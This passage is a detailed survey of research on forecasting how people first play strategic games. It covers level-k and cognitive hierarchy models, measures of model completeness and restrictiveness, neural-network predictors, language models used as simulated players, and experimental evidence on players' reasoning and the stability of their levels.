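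To find what the fixed models lacked, Zhu and colleagues used a network to set the behavioural model's parameters for each game, then used that model to make the forecast. Varying only the amount of noise raised the level-1 model's completeness from 82% to 91%. When the network also set the mix of levels and players' beliefs about others' noise, completeness reached 97%. Most of what the simpler models miss is therefore how consistently people respond to payoffs, which varies predictably from game to game.

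Zhu and colleagues also conclude that variation in players' own noise matters more than variation in their beliefs about others' noise. In the level-2 model, completeness was 94% when the network set only players' own noise and 74% when it set only their beliefs. But the model reached 86% with fixed parameters, and the network could have matched that by returning the same value for every game. Something evidently went wrong in training, so the comparison is weak evidence that beliefs matter less.

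A ceiling set by one network's performance could be too low, since a better algorithm might find regularities that the network missed. Each game has about 39 recorded choices, so even a forecaster who knew the true shares would miss the observed ones by chance. This unavoidable error can be estimated from the data. The average squared distance of the observed shares from one half is 0.0875, so the average of share × (1 − share) is 0.25 − 0.0875 = 0.1625. Dividing by 38, one less than the number of choices, gives an unavoidable error of about 0.0043. The network's error was 0.0073, so it achieved roughly 96% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Against this stricter ceiling, noisy level-1 with risk aversion is 79% complete instead of 82%, and the best combined model is 94% complete instead of 97%.

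These figures come from a narrow class of games. Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. This excluded all versions of matching pennies, the type of game on which Wright and Leyton-Brown's best established model did not come first. They also included fewer games with a dominated action than random payoffs would produce. Each player had only two actions, which leaves little room for different kinds of mistake, so the same models may miss more of the predictable behaviour in larger games.

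### What makes a game hard

A network that sets the noise for each game predicts well but does not explain why some games produce more noise than others. Zhu and colleagues therefore regressed the network's noise values on a long list of game properties using LASSO, which drops the less useful ones. Seven properties remained, and the complexity index is their weighted sum. The properties are on a common scale, so the weights in the preprint are comparable.

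| Property of the game | Weight |
|---|---|
| Player's highest payoff minus the opponent's highest payoff | +0.85 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's own payoffs | +0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning needed to settle on an action | +0.38 |
| Player's highest payoff | +0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity of the player's two actions | +0.28 |
| Asymmetry between the players | −0.09 |

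Excess dissimilarity measures how much a player must trade off gains in one column against losses in the other. Suppose one row pays 17 in the first column and 30 in the second, while the other pays 34 and 15. The rows differ by 17 in the first column and 15 in the second, an average of 16, but their average payoffs differ by only 1, so the excess dissimilarity is 16 − 1 = 15. If one row were better in both columns, the excess dissimilarity would be zero.

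People took longer over games with a high index, as they should if the index measures difficulty, but its correlation with response times was only 0.21. Zhu and colleagues then preregistered a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new players, who rated after each choice how certain they were that it was their best decision. The index had a correlation of 0.23 with response times and 0.24 with uncertainty. As in the main experiment, players' choices depended less on the difference in expected payoff when the index was high.

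These correlations show that the index captures some real difficulty, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between games in response times or uncertainty. It explains only a third of the variation in the network's noise values, and a similar regression for beliefs about others' noise explains 2%. Two of the seven weights have the opposite sign from what Zhu and colleagues expected. They thought a higher maximum payoff would make a game simpler and asymmetry would make it more complex.

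The scale of the payoffs may explain the first of these surprises. If people are not much more careful when payoffs are larger, the fitted precision has to fall in games with large payoffs. Those games would then score as complex on the index even if they were no harder to think about. The positive weight on the variance of payoffs could have the same cause.

### Networks that learn level-0 behaviour

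In 2016, Jason Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet, a network that learns its level-0 behaviour from data. Its first layers each recalculate every cell of the payoff table from the cell's own value and the largest values in its row and column. Changing the order of the actions therefore doesn't change the forecast for each one, and the same network can handle games of any size. These layers produce a forecast of level-0 play, and later layers add higher levels that respond to it.

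D'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's level-0 part could itself reason about an opponent, then measured how much this ability helped the network predict play. Their replacement, ElementaryNet, lacks the ability because it first merges the two players' payoffs in each cell. They trained versions of both networks on 26,553 recorded choices from 366 games in 12 studies, and repeated the training on 250 random divisions of the games.

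Without any higher levels, GameNet predicted about as well as a five-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy with two simple level-0 rules, while ElementaryNet predicted worse than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy with uniform level-0 players. So the people in the data reasoned strategically in ways that a network without strategic reasoning cannot imitate. When d'Eon and colleagues added one explicit higher level to each network, they could no longer detect a statistical difference between the two. A single noisy step of reasoning was enough to replace whatever strategic reasoning GameNet had learned in its level-0 part.

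A version of ElementaryNet restricted to the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference predicted about as well as one that learned its own combinations of payoffs. The comparison could have missed a small advantage for either version, because accuracy depended heavily on which games fell into the test data, and 366 games are few for a neural network. Adding more levels of reasoning made ElementaryNet's forecasts worse, perhaps because of overfitting.

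### Whether a model could have failed

High completeness can mean that a model has captured how people behave, or that it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They invent random patterns of behaviour, fit the model to each, and record how much error remains even with the best parameter values:

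restrictiveness = average of (model's error / naive baseline's error) over the random patterns

Both errors exclude the error that even a perfect forecast would make. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can fit every pattern, and 1 means it never does better than the baseline. Haile and colleagues' theorem implies that the general form of QRE would score 0 on a single game.

The researcher decides which patterns are conceivable. For games with three actions per player, Fudenberg and colleagues required only that people choose a strictly dominated action at most a third of the time and a strictly dominant one at least a third of the time. They generated 100 patterns, each covering 466 games, and compared the results with 21,393 real choices. For contrast, they tested prospect theory, a leading account of how people value lotteries.

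| Model | Parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (lotteries) | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Noisy level-1 | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory is 95% complete on real data, compared with 44% for the cognitive hierarchy. But prospect theory is also 71% complete, on average, on invented data, so it would have achieved much of that score whatever people did. None of the three game models was more than 28% complete on any invented pattern. Their scores on real data are lower than prospect theory's but are stronger evidence that the models describe something specific about people.

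Some of this contrast comes from the test itself. In the invented patterns, behaviour in one game has almost no connection with behaviour in another, so any model that uses the same one or two parameters for all 466 games will fit them badly. Comparisons between models on the same games are more informative. Noisy level-1 and quantal cognitive hierarchy fit the real data equally well, but the hierarchy model also fits more of the invented patterns. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore suggest that level-1 may be the better model of initial play.

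In Wright and Leyton-Brown's pool, by contrast, a model with only noisy level-1 players predicted much worse than the full hierarchy. Most of the 466 games come from Fudenberg and Liang's online experiments, so the value of further reasoning steps probably depends on the games. ElementaryNet also needed only one higher level, and more than half of its games came from the same experiments.

This measure of restrictiveness ignores how plausible the parameter values are. Adding a parameter can never raise it, even if the parameter hardly varies in practice. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* extends the measure to account for how the parameters are distributed. On the extended measure, a theory that allows only one value for each parameter is as restrictive as possible, whatever its formula, because it makes only one prediction.

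The same question applies to the 97% that Zhu and colleagues reached. In a game with two actions, a noisy level-1 model whose precision is set for that game can produce any share from 50% to 100% for the action it favours. If players' beliefs can also vary by game, even the favoured action can change. A researcher who fitted these parameters separately to each game would therefore learn very little from a close match. Zhu and colleagues' network instead predicted the parameters from the payoffs of games outside its training data. Their most flexible combined model, trained only on the main experiment, predicted the 500 follow-up games with a squared error of 0.0081, about half the 0.0160 of the best model with fixed parameters.

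## Predicting play in new kinds of game

Zhu and colleagues' network predicted play well in 500 follow-up games, but these were also two-by-two games. Its input is exactly eight payoffs, so it can't be used for a game with three actions. A test on held-out games estimates how well a model will predict play in further games drawn in the same way, but the model may be more or less accurate in other kinds of game. Level-1 reasoning predicted play well in Fudenberg and Liang's random games but not in the games they designed to defeat it, and the λ fitted to the four-move centipede game failed in the six-move version. Someone who wants to forecast play in a new auction or negotiation seldom has a random sample of similar games to learn from.

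### Theories and algorithms on unfamiliar data

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is applied to new data, using lotteries instead of games. In each experiment, people stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 papers.

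They compared two economic theories with two flexible algorithms. Expected utility theory has one parameter, for risk aversion, and their version of prospect theory has four. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to lotteries similar to the one being predicted. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, both algorithms had smaller errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were modest, with prospect theory's error on average 6% larger than the random forest's and expected utility's 21% larger.

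For the transfer test, Andrews and colleagues set each model's parameters on one group and scored its predictions on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models could reach when fitted directly to the second group. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the move cost nothing. They then reported the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these ratios. If a new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones, its ratio will fall in this range with a probability of at least

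2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 81%

The range was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest's best results matched prospect theory's, but its worst were much worse. The gap narrowed when the models were trained on three groups instead of one.

Flexible algorithms did worse than the theories when the lotteries were new, but this does not seem to be because they pick up the quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested that explanation on samples from 30 countries in which people had valued nearly identical sets of lotteries. The theories and algorithms had practically the same transfer errors, so the algorithms predicted the valuations of new people about as well as the theories did.

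For example, suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this predicts $3 for every lottery. In expected utility theory, the same observation gives an estimate of risk aversion. A lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise should be worth at least $10 to anyone. The tree still predicts $3 for it, while the theory predicts just under $11.

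A new kind of game resembles a new lottery more than a new group of people, so these results give some reason to expect behavioural models to predict play in new kinds of game better than a network trained on payoff tables. But this is an inference from individual choices to games. The theory of lotteries also describes its subject unusually well, and a theory of games with the wrong structure will make the same errors in new games.

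### Language-model players in 1,490 games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried to predict play in games for which no data existed. They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, play the part of people, and wrote ten instructions for it, some of which told it how far to reason. They then looked for the mixture of instructions that best matched the 108 requests in Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game. The instruction "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" received 47% of the weight, and one that varied between levels 0 and 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to instructions to pick low numbers at random or take the safest amount.

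Without instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 shekels 87% of the time, while 12% of people did. The mixture reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and people's by 89%, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. But a good fit to one game proves little, because Manning and Horton also fitted the 11–20 game perfectly with a mixture of players who each always chose one fixed number. A mixture of historical figures, 89% of it Julius Caesar, hardly improved on GPT-4o without instructions.

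Manning and Horton therefore checked every mixture on two variants of the game that Arad and Rubinstein had also run. The level-k mixture cut the mismatch by 84% in one and 71% in the other. The fixed-number players and the historical figures failed this check. They then ran four new games, in which 955 people chose numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The level-k mixture's mismatch was 53 to 73% smaller than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of these games, the mixture also predicted people's choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data, shifted to the new range of numbers. Human choices from a nearly identical game can therefore be a poor predictor when the players and the setting change.

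The main test used a family of 883,320 games, by Manning and Horton's count. In each game, two players each choose a whole number, earn points that usually depend on their own number, and may earn a bonus that depends on both choices. The games differ in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, and the rules for earning points and the bonus. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and earn two points less than that number. Both get ten extra points if their numbers differ by exactly six. Some games reward coordination, some are competitive, and in some the bonus is impossible to earn.

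Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game. Each person played one game once. One in a hundred received a dollar for every point, and those bonuses averaged $23. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. For each game, 100 language-model players made one choice each, and the forecast was the share of them that chose each number. The researchers had fixed the mixture months before they created the games, and preregistered the experiment and analysis.

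People's actual choices were, on geometric average, 1.54 times as probable under this forecast as under that of GPT-4o without instructions. The ratio was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5. Because the researchers sampled the games at random, the results should hold for the whole family, but the family contains only symmetric two-player games about choosing a number.

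### Whether the hierarchy did worse than Nash

Nash equilibrium's apparent advantage over the cognitive hierarchy in the 1.38 and 1.48 figures depends on how Manning and Horton handled zero probabilities. If real, it would contradict most of the evidence on initial play. In 54% of cases, people chose a number to which the equilibrium gave no probability, so its forecast could not be scored by likelihood without adjustment. Manning and Horton therefore mixed 20% uniform random play into the equilibrium forecast and both language-model forecasts. They added none to the hierarchy, in which 22% of players are at level 0 and already choose at random.

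They also report results for three other amounts of random play. The table converts all the results to the same score, which is the probability a forecast gave to people's actual choices divided by the probability under uniform guessing. A forecast that scores below 1 is worse than guessing.

| Random play added | Level-k players (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o without instructions | Nash equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 (nothing added) |
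|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 1.24 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.82 |

The hierarchy predicts clearly better than Nash equilibrium when 5% or 10% random play is mixed into the equilibrium forecast, but worse at 20% and 30%. The 20% row is the closest to a fair comparison, because both forecasts then contain about the same amount of random play. Nash equilibrium predicts slightly better there, but both do worse than uniform guessing. It is therefore more informative to compare the language-model players with uniform guessing, against which they score 1.22. In a game with ten numbers, that score means giving a typical choice a probability of about 12% instead of 10%.

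The equilibrium and the hierarchy score badly because their predictions are overconfident, even though their top-rated number is right more often than that of the level-k players. People chose the number that the equilibrium rated most likely 30.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the hierarchy and 24.3% for the level-k players. But when the hierarchy is wrong, its score suffers badly. In a game with ten numbers, it gives a probability of 2.2% to any number that only level-0 players choose, while uniform guessing gives it 10%. The level-k players spread their choices more widely, and 94% of people chose a number that at least one of them had picked.

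The Nash forecast also relied on a rule from outside the theory to choose among equilibria. Only 467 of the games had a single symmetric equilibrium, and one had 10,051. When a game had several, Manning and Horton chose among them with a procedure based on one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which favours equilibria that are good for both players or safe when a player is unsure what the other will do. That probably helps the forecast in coordination games, as it did in Fudenberg and Liang's experiments, and a hierarchy that starts from random play has no such rule.

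### The borrowed τ

The hierarchy's score depends heavily on τ, and Manning and Horton tried only 1.5. At τ = 0 everyone is at level 0, so the forecast is uniform guessing and the score is 1. Fitting τ to these games would therefore give a score of at least 1, and the language-model players' advantage would fall from 1.48 to 1.22 or less.

Fitting τ to the test data would have been unfair because the aim was to predict play in games without data. Manning and Horton write that they had no compelling value except the one in the literature. But the literature contained others, including Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates of 0.5 to 0.8. Those values would probably have made the forecast less overconfident, though by how much would have to be calculated.

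Manning and Horton did not include a stronger rival model, quantal cognitive hierarchy. They could have directly used the parameter values that Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest for payoffs in expected cents, because each point in these games gave a 1% chance of a dollar, or one expected cent. With the suggested λ of 0.20, a player above level 0 is only 1.22 times as likely to choose one number as another worth one point less, which spreads the forecast over neighbouring numbers. Manning and Horton added the comparison with the plain hierarchy after readers suggested it, so it was not preregistered.

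Their experiment is good evidence that instructions tuned on 108 choices in one game can improve a language model's forecasts in many related games. It is weak evidence that language models predict better than behavioural game theory, because the only behavioural model tested had no payoff-sensitive noise and a τ that is probably too high. The gain over guessing was statistically significant for only seven of the eleven bonus rules.

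### Language models as stand-ins for people

GPT-4o without instructions scored below uniform guessing in every row of the table, mainly because its choices varied too little. Newer models' choices can also vary too little. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on Goeree and Holt's matching pennies: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When Row's prize was eight times the base payoff, as in the 320-cent version, the models reasoned step by step and chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% among people.

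The models matched people less closely elsewhere. As Column in the same game, people chose Left 16% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-6 Luna and 47% for Nemotron. In the symmetric version, the models playing Row chose each action about half the time overall, as people did. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, and the models almost always chose the first one. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. A researcher who used a single order would have concluded that almost everyone plays the same action.

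Foster also gave the models the probabilities and asked them only to choose accordingly. None did so reliably without a random-number tool. Researchers therefore can't count on getting a realistic spread of choices by describing it in the prompt.

People differ in how far they reason, but one model asked the same question repeatedly may reason equally far each time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the guessing game with Qwen 2.5 models, an older series, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Some settings reproduced part of the spread in human guesses, but Teo concludes that they did not reproduce the reasoning behind it. Each model behaved like a player at one fixed level of reasoning, which depended on its size. Teo could compare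 the models only with published distributions of human guesses, which is a rougher test than scoring forecasts of individual choices.

Manning and Horton's mixture avoids this problem by giving different players different instructions, with weights taken from human data. That may be why it succeeded where a single prompt fails. The studies by Foster and Teo don't test such mixtures, so they don't contradict the result.

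The errors from single prompts often run in the same direction. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects fifteen studies that compare language models with people, and finds that the models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Most of the models are several generations old, and Teo could seldom get the size of the difference from the published abstracts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that in repeated games, GPT-4o, o1 and four Claude and DeepSeek models followed human-like rules of thumb more rigidly than people do.

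Researchers can also forecast human play from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without having the model play. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of models from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

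In about four out of five pairs of base and aligned models, the aligned model better predicted how people played Zhu and colleagues' 2,416 two-by-two games. Its predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, which had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of people choosing each action. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Alignment training therefore seems to improve predictions of initial play but worsen them once players respond to each other's past behaviour.

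These comparisons between language models do not show that either kind predicts well. Shapira and colleagues scored forecasts by correlation, which ignores whether the predicted shares are too high or too extreme. They also left out pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3 with human choices. In the same games, Nash equilibrium had low completeness despite a respectable correlation, so a forecast can correlate with human choices and still predict them poorly.

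A different approach is to train a language model directly on human choices. Centaur, the best-known example, was trained on Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) evaluates it on a task in which people repeatedly choose between options whose chances of reward drift over time. Centaur assigned a probability of about 60% to a typical human choice, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. The task has no opponent, so a model can score well on it without predicting what one person expects another to do.

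## Evidence on how players reason

A model can forecast choices correctly and still misdescribe the reasoning behind them, because different kinds of reasoning can lead to the same choice. In Nagel's guessing game with a multiplier of 2/3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2. Another player might rule out every guess above 66.7 as dominated, treat the remaining numbers as equally likely, expect an average of 33.3, and so also guess 22.2. The two methods give the same guess at every further step, and for any multiplier below one, so no amount of data on guesses in such games can show which method a player used.

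Their predictions differ in other games. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had pairs of players each guess a number within their own limits. Players earned more the closer their guess was to their own target times their partner's guess. In one game, one player could guess from 100 to 900 and had a target of 1.3, and the partner could guess from 300 to 900 and had a target of 0.7.

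| Player's rule | Expected guess by the partner | Player's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Anything from 300 to 900, averaging 600 | 780 |
| Level 2 | 350 (0.7 × 500) | 455 |
| Level 3 | 546 (0.7 × 780) | 709.8 |
| One round of dominance | Anything from 300 to 630, averaging 465 | 604.5 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 390 |

The limit of 630 in the dominance row is the most the partner could sensibly guess (0.7 × 900). A forecaster who had used the wrong rule to explain the guesses of 22.2 would miss by about 150 here.

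The reasoning also matters when the payoffs stay the same but people's information changes. Someone who follows the rule of always picking the action with the highest average payoff behaves exactly like a level-1 player. But a level-1 player in the strict sense picks that action because she believes her opponent chooses at random. If she heard that the opponent was an expert, she might change her choice, while the person following the rule would have no reason to.

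### What players look at

One way to study reasoning is to hide the payoffs and record which ones people uncover. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) had 45 students at the University of Arizona play 18 games without feedback, with each payoff hidden in a closed box on a screen. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time and without taking notes. A level-1 player needs to see only her own payoffs, while anyone who predicts the opponent's choice from the opponent's incentives must also open the opponent's boxes.

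Costa-Gomes and colleagues worked out which payoffs a player must see under each of nine decision rules, and which she would open one after another to compare. They then estimated how likely each player was to be following each rule. Costa-Gomes and Crawford later used the same method in 16 guessing games, where the boxes hid the players' limits and targets.

| | 18 matrix games | 16 guessing games |
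|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 88 |
| Assigned to one rule from choices alone | 38 (84%) | 58 (66%) |
| Assigned to one rule from choices and look-ups | 43 (96%) | 55 (63%) |
| Of these, level 1 | 19 | 29 |
| Of these, level 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Of these, equilibrium | 0 | 10 |

The studies' percentages are not comparable because the standards for assigning people to rules differed. In the matrix games, a person was assigned to one of nine rules if that rule had a probability of at least 90%. This only requires the rule to fit much better than the other eight. Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated that even level-1 players whose look-ups closely matched their rule chose its action just 75% of the time when there were two actions, compared with 50% for random choice.

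In the guessing games, the assigned rule also had to predict a person's guesses better than random guessing and better than nearly all of 87 artificial rules, each copied from another participant's guesses. Costa-Gomes and Crawford doubt that any model would do much better than a random one for the people who failed this test. The guesses of many others leave little doubt about their rule, since 43 of the 88 people exactly matched one rule's guess in at least seven games, with between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from.

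Adding look-up data changed the most likely rule for 16 of the 45 people in the matrix games. It also helped tell level-1 players from optimists, who pick the action with the highest possible payoff. The two rules recommend the same action in all 18 games, but level-1 players have to compare average payoffs, and 10 of the 11 people who could have been either searched more like level-1 players. In the guessing games, look-ups changed few classifications, probably because an exact guess out of hundreds is already strong evidence of the rule behind it.

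Look-ups are better at ruling out a kind of reasoning than at confirming one. A player who never opens the opponent's boxes cannot be working out the opponent's best response, but a player who opens every box may just be curious. Several people in the guessing games began by opening all six boxes in order. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not show statistically that the more closely people's look-ups matched a rule, the more often they followed it, though their test was weak.

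Having to open boxes to see the payoffs does not explain why people depart from equilibrium. In the matrix games, players made the equilibrium choice 86% of the time when they had two actions, one of them dominant, but only 11% of the time when they had three actions and needed three rounds of eliminating dominated actions. A separate group that saw all the payoffs at once did only slightly better. Another group, which learned some game theory and earned money for finding the equilibrium, reached 88% in the harder games with the payoffs still hidden. Lack of ability probably explains part of the difference, though, since only 15 of the 32 people recruited for training passed the test at the end.

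### Noise in individual choices

Forecasts of pooled data improve greatly when models include payoff-sensitive noise, meaning that players make an error less often the more it would lower their payoff. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, however, including this noise significantly improved the fit for only 34 of the 88 participants. The test has little power for people who made few errors, but it provides no evidence that payoff-sensitive noise describes everyone.

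People also did not seem to allow for noise in others' play. If level-2 players allowed for it, as quantal level-k assumes, their guesses in these games should fall between the exact level-1 and level-2 guesses. Only one person guessed in that range in as many as ten games, while 12 people matched the exact level-2 guess in at least seven. Quantal level-k's assumption that level-2 players expect a lot of noise in others' play may therefore help forecast a population's behaviour without describing what most level-2 players believe.

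The same data cannot be used to distinguish the level-k model from the cognitive hierarchy model. With τ = 1.5, level-2 and level-3 players in the cognitive hierarchy both make the same guess as level-2 players in the level-k model, because the payoffs in these games reward responding to the middle of the distribution of guesses a player expects.

### Eye-tracking

Eye-tracking records what people look at without making them open boxes to see the payoffs. Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli (2015), in *Strategic sophistication and attention in games*, found that gaze patterns differed between people but stayed the same for each person across classes of game. They could use these patterns to predict whether someone would make equilibrium choices in other classes of game, and to attribute departures from equilibrium to limited reasoning or to social motives. People therefore differed consistently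 in how far they reasoned and in whether they cared about the other player's earnings.

Classifications of individuals can still be unstable. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) describes an eye-tracking study in which Chen and others had people play two-person games on a grid. When Chen's team repeatedly resampled each person's data, only 8 of 17 people kept their original classification in at least 95% of the samples.

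### Choices and stated beliefs

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models explain choices by beliefs, but researchers usually infer those beliefs from the choices. For *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) asked participants to play 14 games with three actions per player and to state how they expected their opponents to play. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker report in the working-paper version that participants, on average, failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Participants choosing at random would have failed in two thirds of them, so stated beliefs and choices were related, but not closely.

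Random error does not seem to explain the gap between players' choices and their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a single statistical model to both, allowing for errors in each, and still rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent. Players' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices did, as if they considered the opponent's incentives when forecasting but neglected them when choosing an action.

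*Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games* (Polonio and Coricelli, 2019) tracked people's eyes while they chose actions and while they stated beliefs, and found the same thing. Many participants considered the opponent's incentives only when stating beliefs. Others were trying to reach a cooperative outcome, so they did not necessarily want the action that earned them the most money.

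These results fit poorly with the usual account of level 1, in which the player believes the opponent chooses at random. Someone can choose the action with the highest average payoff and, when asked, correctly predict that the opponent will not play at random. For such a person, "level 1" describes how they choose, not what they believe. Costa-Gomes and Crawford attribute the level-k players' departures from equilibrium in their guessing games to mistaken beliefs. They have good evidence that these players followed level-k rules, but they did not ask the players what they expected their partners to guess.

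Asking people about their beliefs might also make them think about opponents they would otherwise ignore, and so create some of the beliefs it is supposed to measure. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking mostly had no significant effect on later choices. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found an effect in repeated asymmetric matching pennies, but only in early rounds and only for players whose own payoffs were strongly asymmetric.

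### Whether a person's level is stable

If a level is a personal trait, people who reason further than others in one game should also do so in the next. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University, who played six of the two-person guessing games and four new "undercutting games". In one undercutting game, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 if the other picks 5 or more, or by picking exactly one less than the other if the other picks 4 or less. Level-1 players pick 4, level-2 players pick 3, level-3 players pick 2, and players at higher levels pick 1, the equilibrium number.

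People's levels in the undercutting games were not correlated with their levels in the guessing games, and only 27% had the same estimated level in both. Knowing that Ann had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games did not even help to predict who would have the higher level in the guessing games. Levels were moderately stable within the undercutting games but not within the guessing games.

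Georganas and colleagues also gave everyone five short tests, including an IQ test, a memory test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores generally did not predict people's levels. Level-1 play correlated weakly with poor short-term memory and with the eye test, which psychologists use to detect autism.

Earlier evidence had looked more favourable. Stahl and Wilson classified 35 of 48 people as stable, but they required only at least a 15% probability that a person was still the same type, given their play in new games. According to figures that Camerer gave Georganas and colleagues, people's average level in the first half of a series of 22 matrix games explained 37% of the variation in the second half. That is a sizeable connection, but the games were all of one kind.

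The instability within the guessing games is the hardest result to reconcile with Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, since the games came from their study. Georganas and colleagues think the instructions explain the difference. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and dismissed anyone who failed a comprehension test that required calculating best responses. The test may have prompted people to reason that way, or removed those who would not. Georganas and colleagues also found substantial instability from game to game when they reanalysed Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data.

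Level-k reasoning may be one of several methods people use, depending on the game and how it is presented. Georganas and colleagues found evidence for this when they changed a guessing game's payoffs so that each player had a dominant action. Anyone who best responds to a belief, whatever it is, should choose that action. Very few people did, and overall behaviour did not change significantly. Most of these players were probably not calculating best responses, so assigning them a level of reasoning would be misleading.

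### Levels that respond to incentives and opponents

Levels could also change from game to game for predictable reasons. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), people act as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. The benefit depends on the payoffs, and the effort depends on how good the person is at analysing that kind of game. This trade-off determines how far people reason, but their choices also depend on how far they think the opponent reasons. Someone who could manage four steps but expects a level-1 opponent will choose like a level-2 player, so an observed level may understate a person's ability.

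Alaoui and Penta tested the model by varying the payoffs, the opponents and what players thought their opponents believed. The levels of reasoning implied by people's choices changed with incentives and with beliefs about the opponent, which a fixed level for each person cannot explain.

When players respond to a change in incentives, their response is ambiguous evidence of deeper reasoning. Suppose the bonus in the 11–20 money request game rose from 20 to 80 shekels. The best response to each request would stay the same, so a model that fixes each player's level of reasoning predicts no change. If people asked for less, they might be reasoning further, but Nash equilibrium also predicts lower requests, with the share of players asking for 11 rising from zero to 44%. Changing only what people know about their opponent is a clearer test because the payoffs, and therefore the equilibrium, stay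 the same.

A later experiment, *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication*, changed how difficult reasoning was through cognitive load, by occupying part of people's mental capacity. Their levels of reasoning again shifted systematically. The results partly support Alaoui and Penta's model, as the shifts mostly agreed with it when people were more cognitively capable or faced less capable opponents.

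Georganas and colleagues also had people play against a random participant and against those with the highest and lowest test scores. Some people changed their choices against the strongest opponent, but neither their levels nor their own test scores predicted who would. Even if people adjust for good reasons, a forecaster may not be able to predict who will.

### Individual types or population averages

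Some people made exactly the same kind of guess across many games, and gaze patterns persisted from one class of game to another. These findings support the view that levels are real types, while the lack of correlation in people's levels between families of games supports the view that levels are summaries of a population. Both sets of results could hold if people have stable habits of attention, such as looking mainly at their own payoffs, but take a different number of steps depending on the game. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

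Many forecasts do not depend on whether each person reasons at the same level in every game. Suppose half of one population always reasons at level 1 and the other half always at level 2, while everyone in a second population is equally likely to use either level in each new game. The two populations will produce the same shares of choices in every game, so a researcher would need to follow individuals to tell them apart. The difference matters for predicting a particular opponent's play from that person's past choices in other games.

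A changing mix of levels is a bigger problem for forecasting a population. Georganas and colleagues found that the mix was very stable across the undercutting games but quite unstable across the guessing games, even though the same people played both.

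## Repeated play and learning

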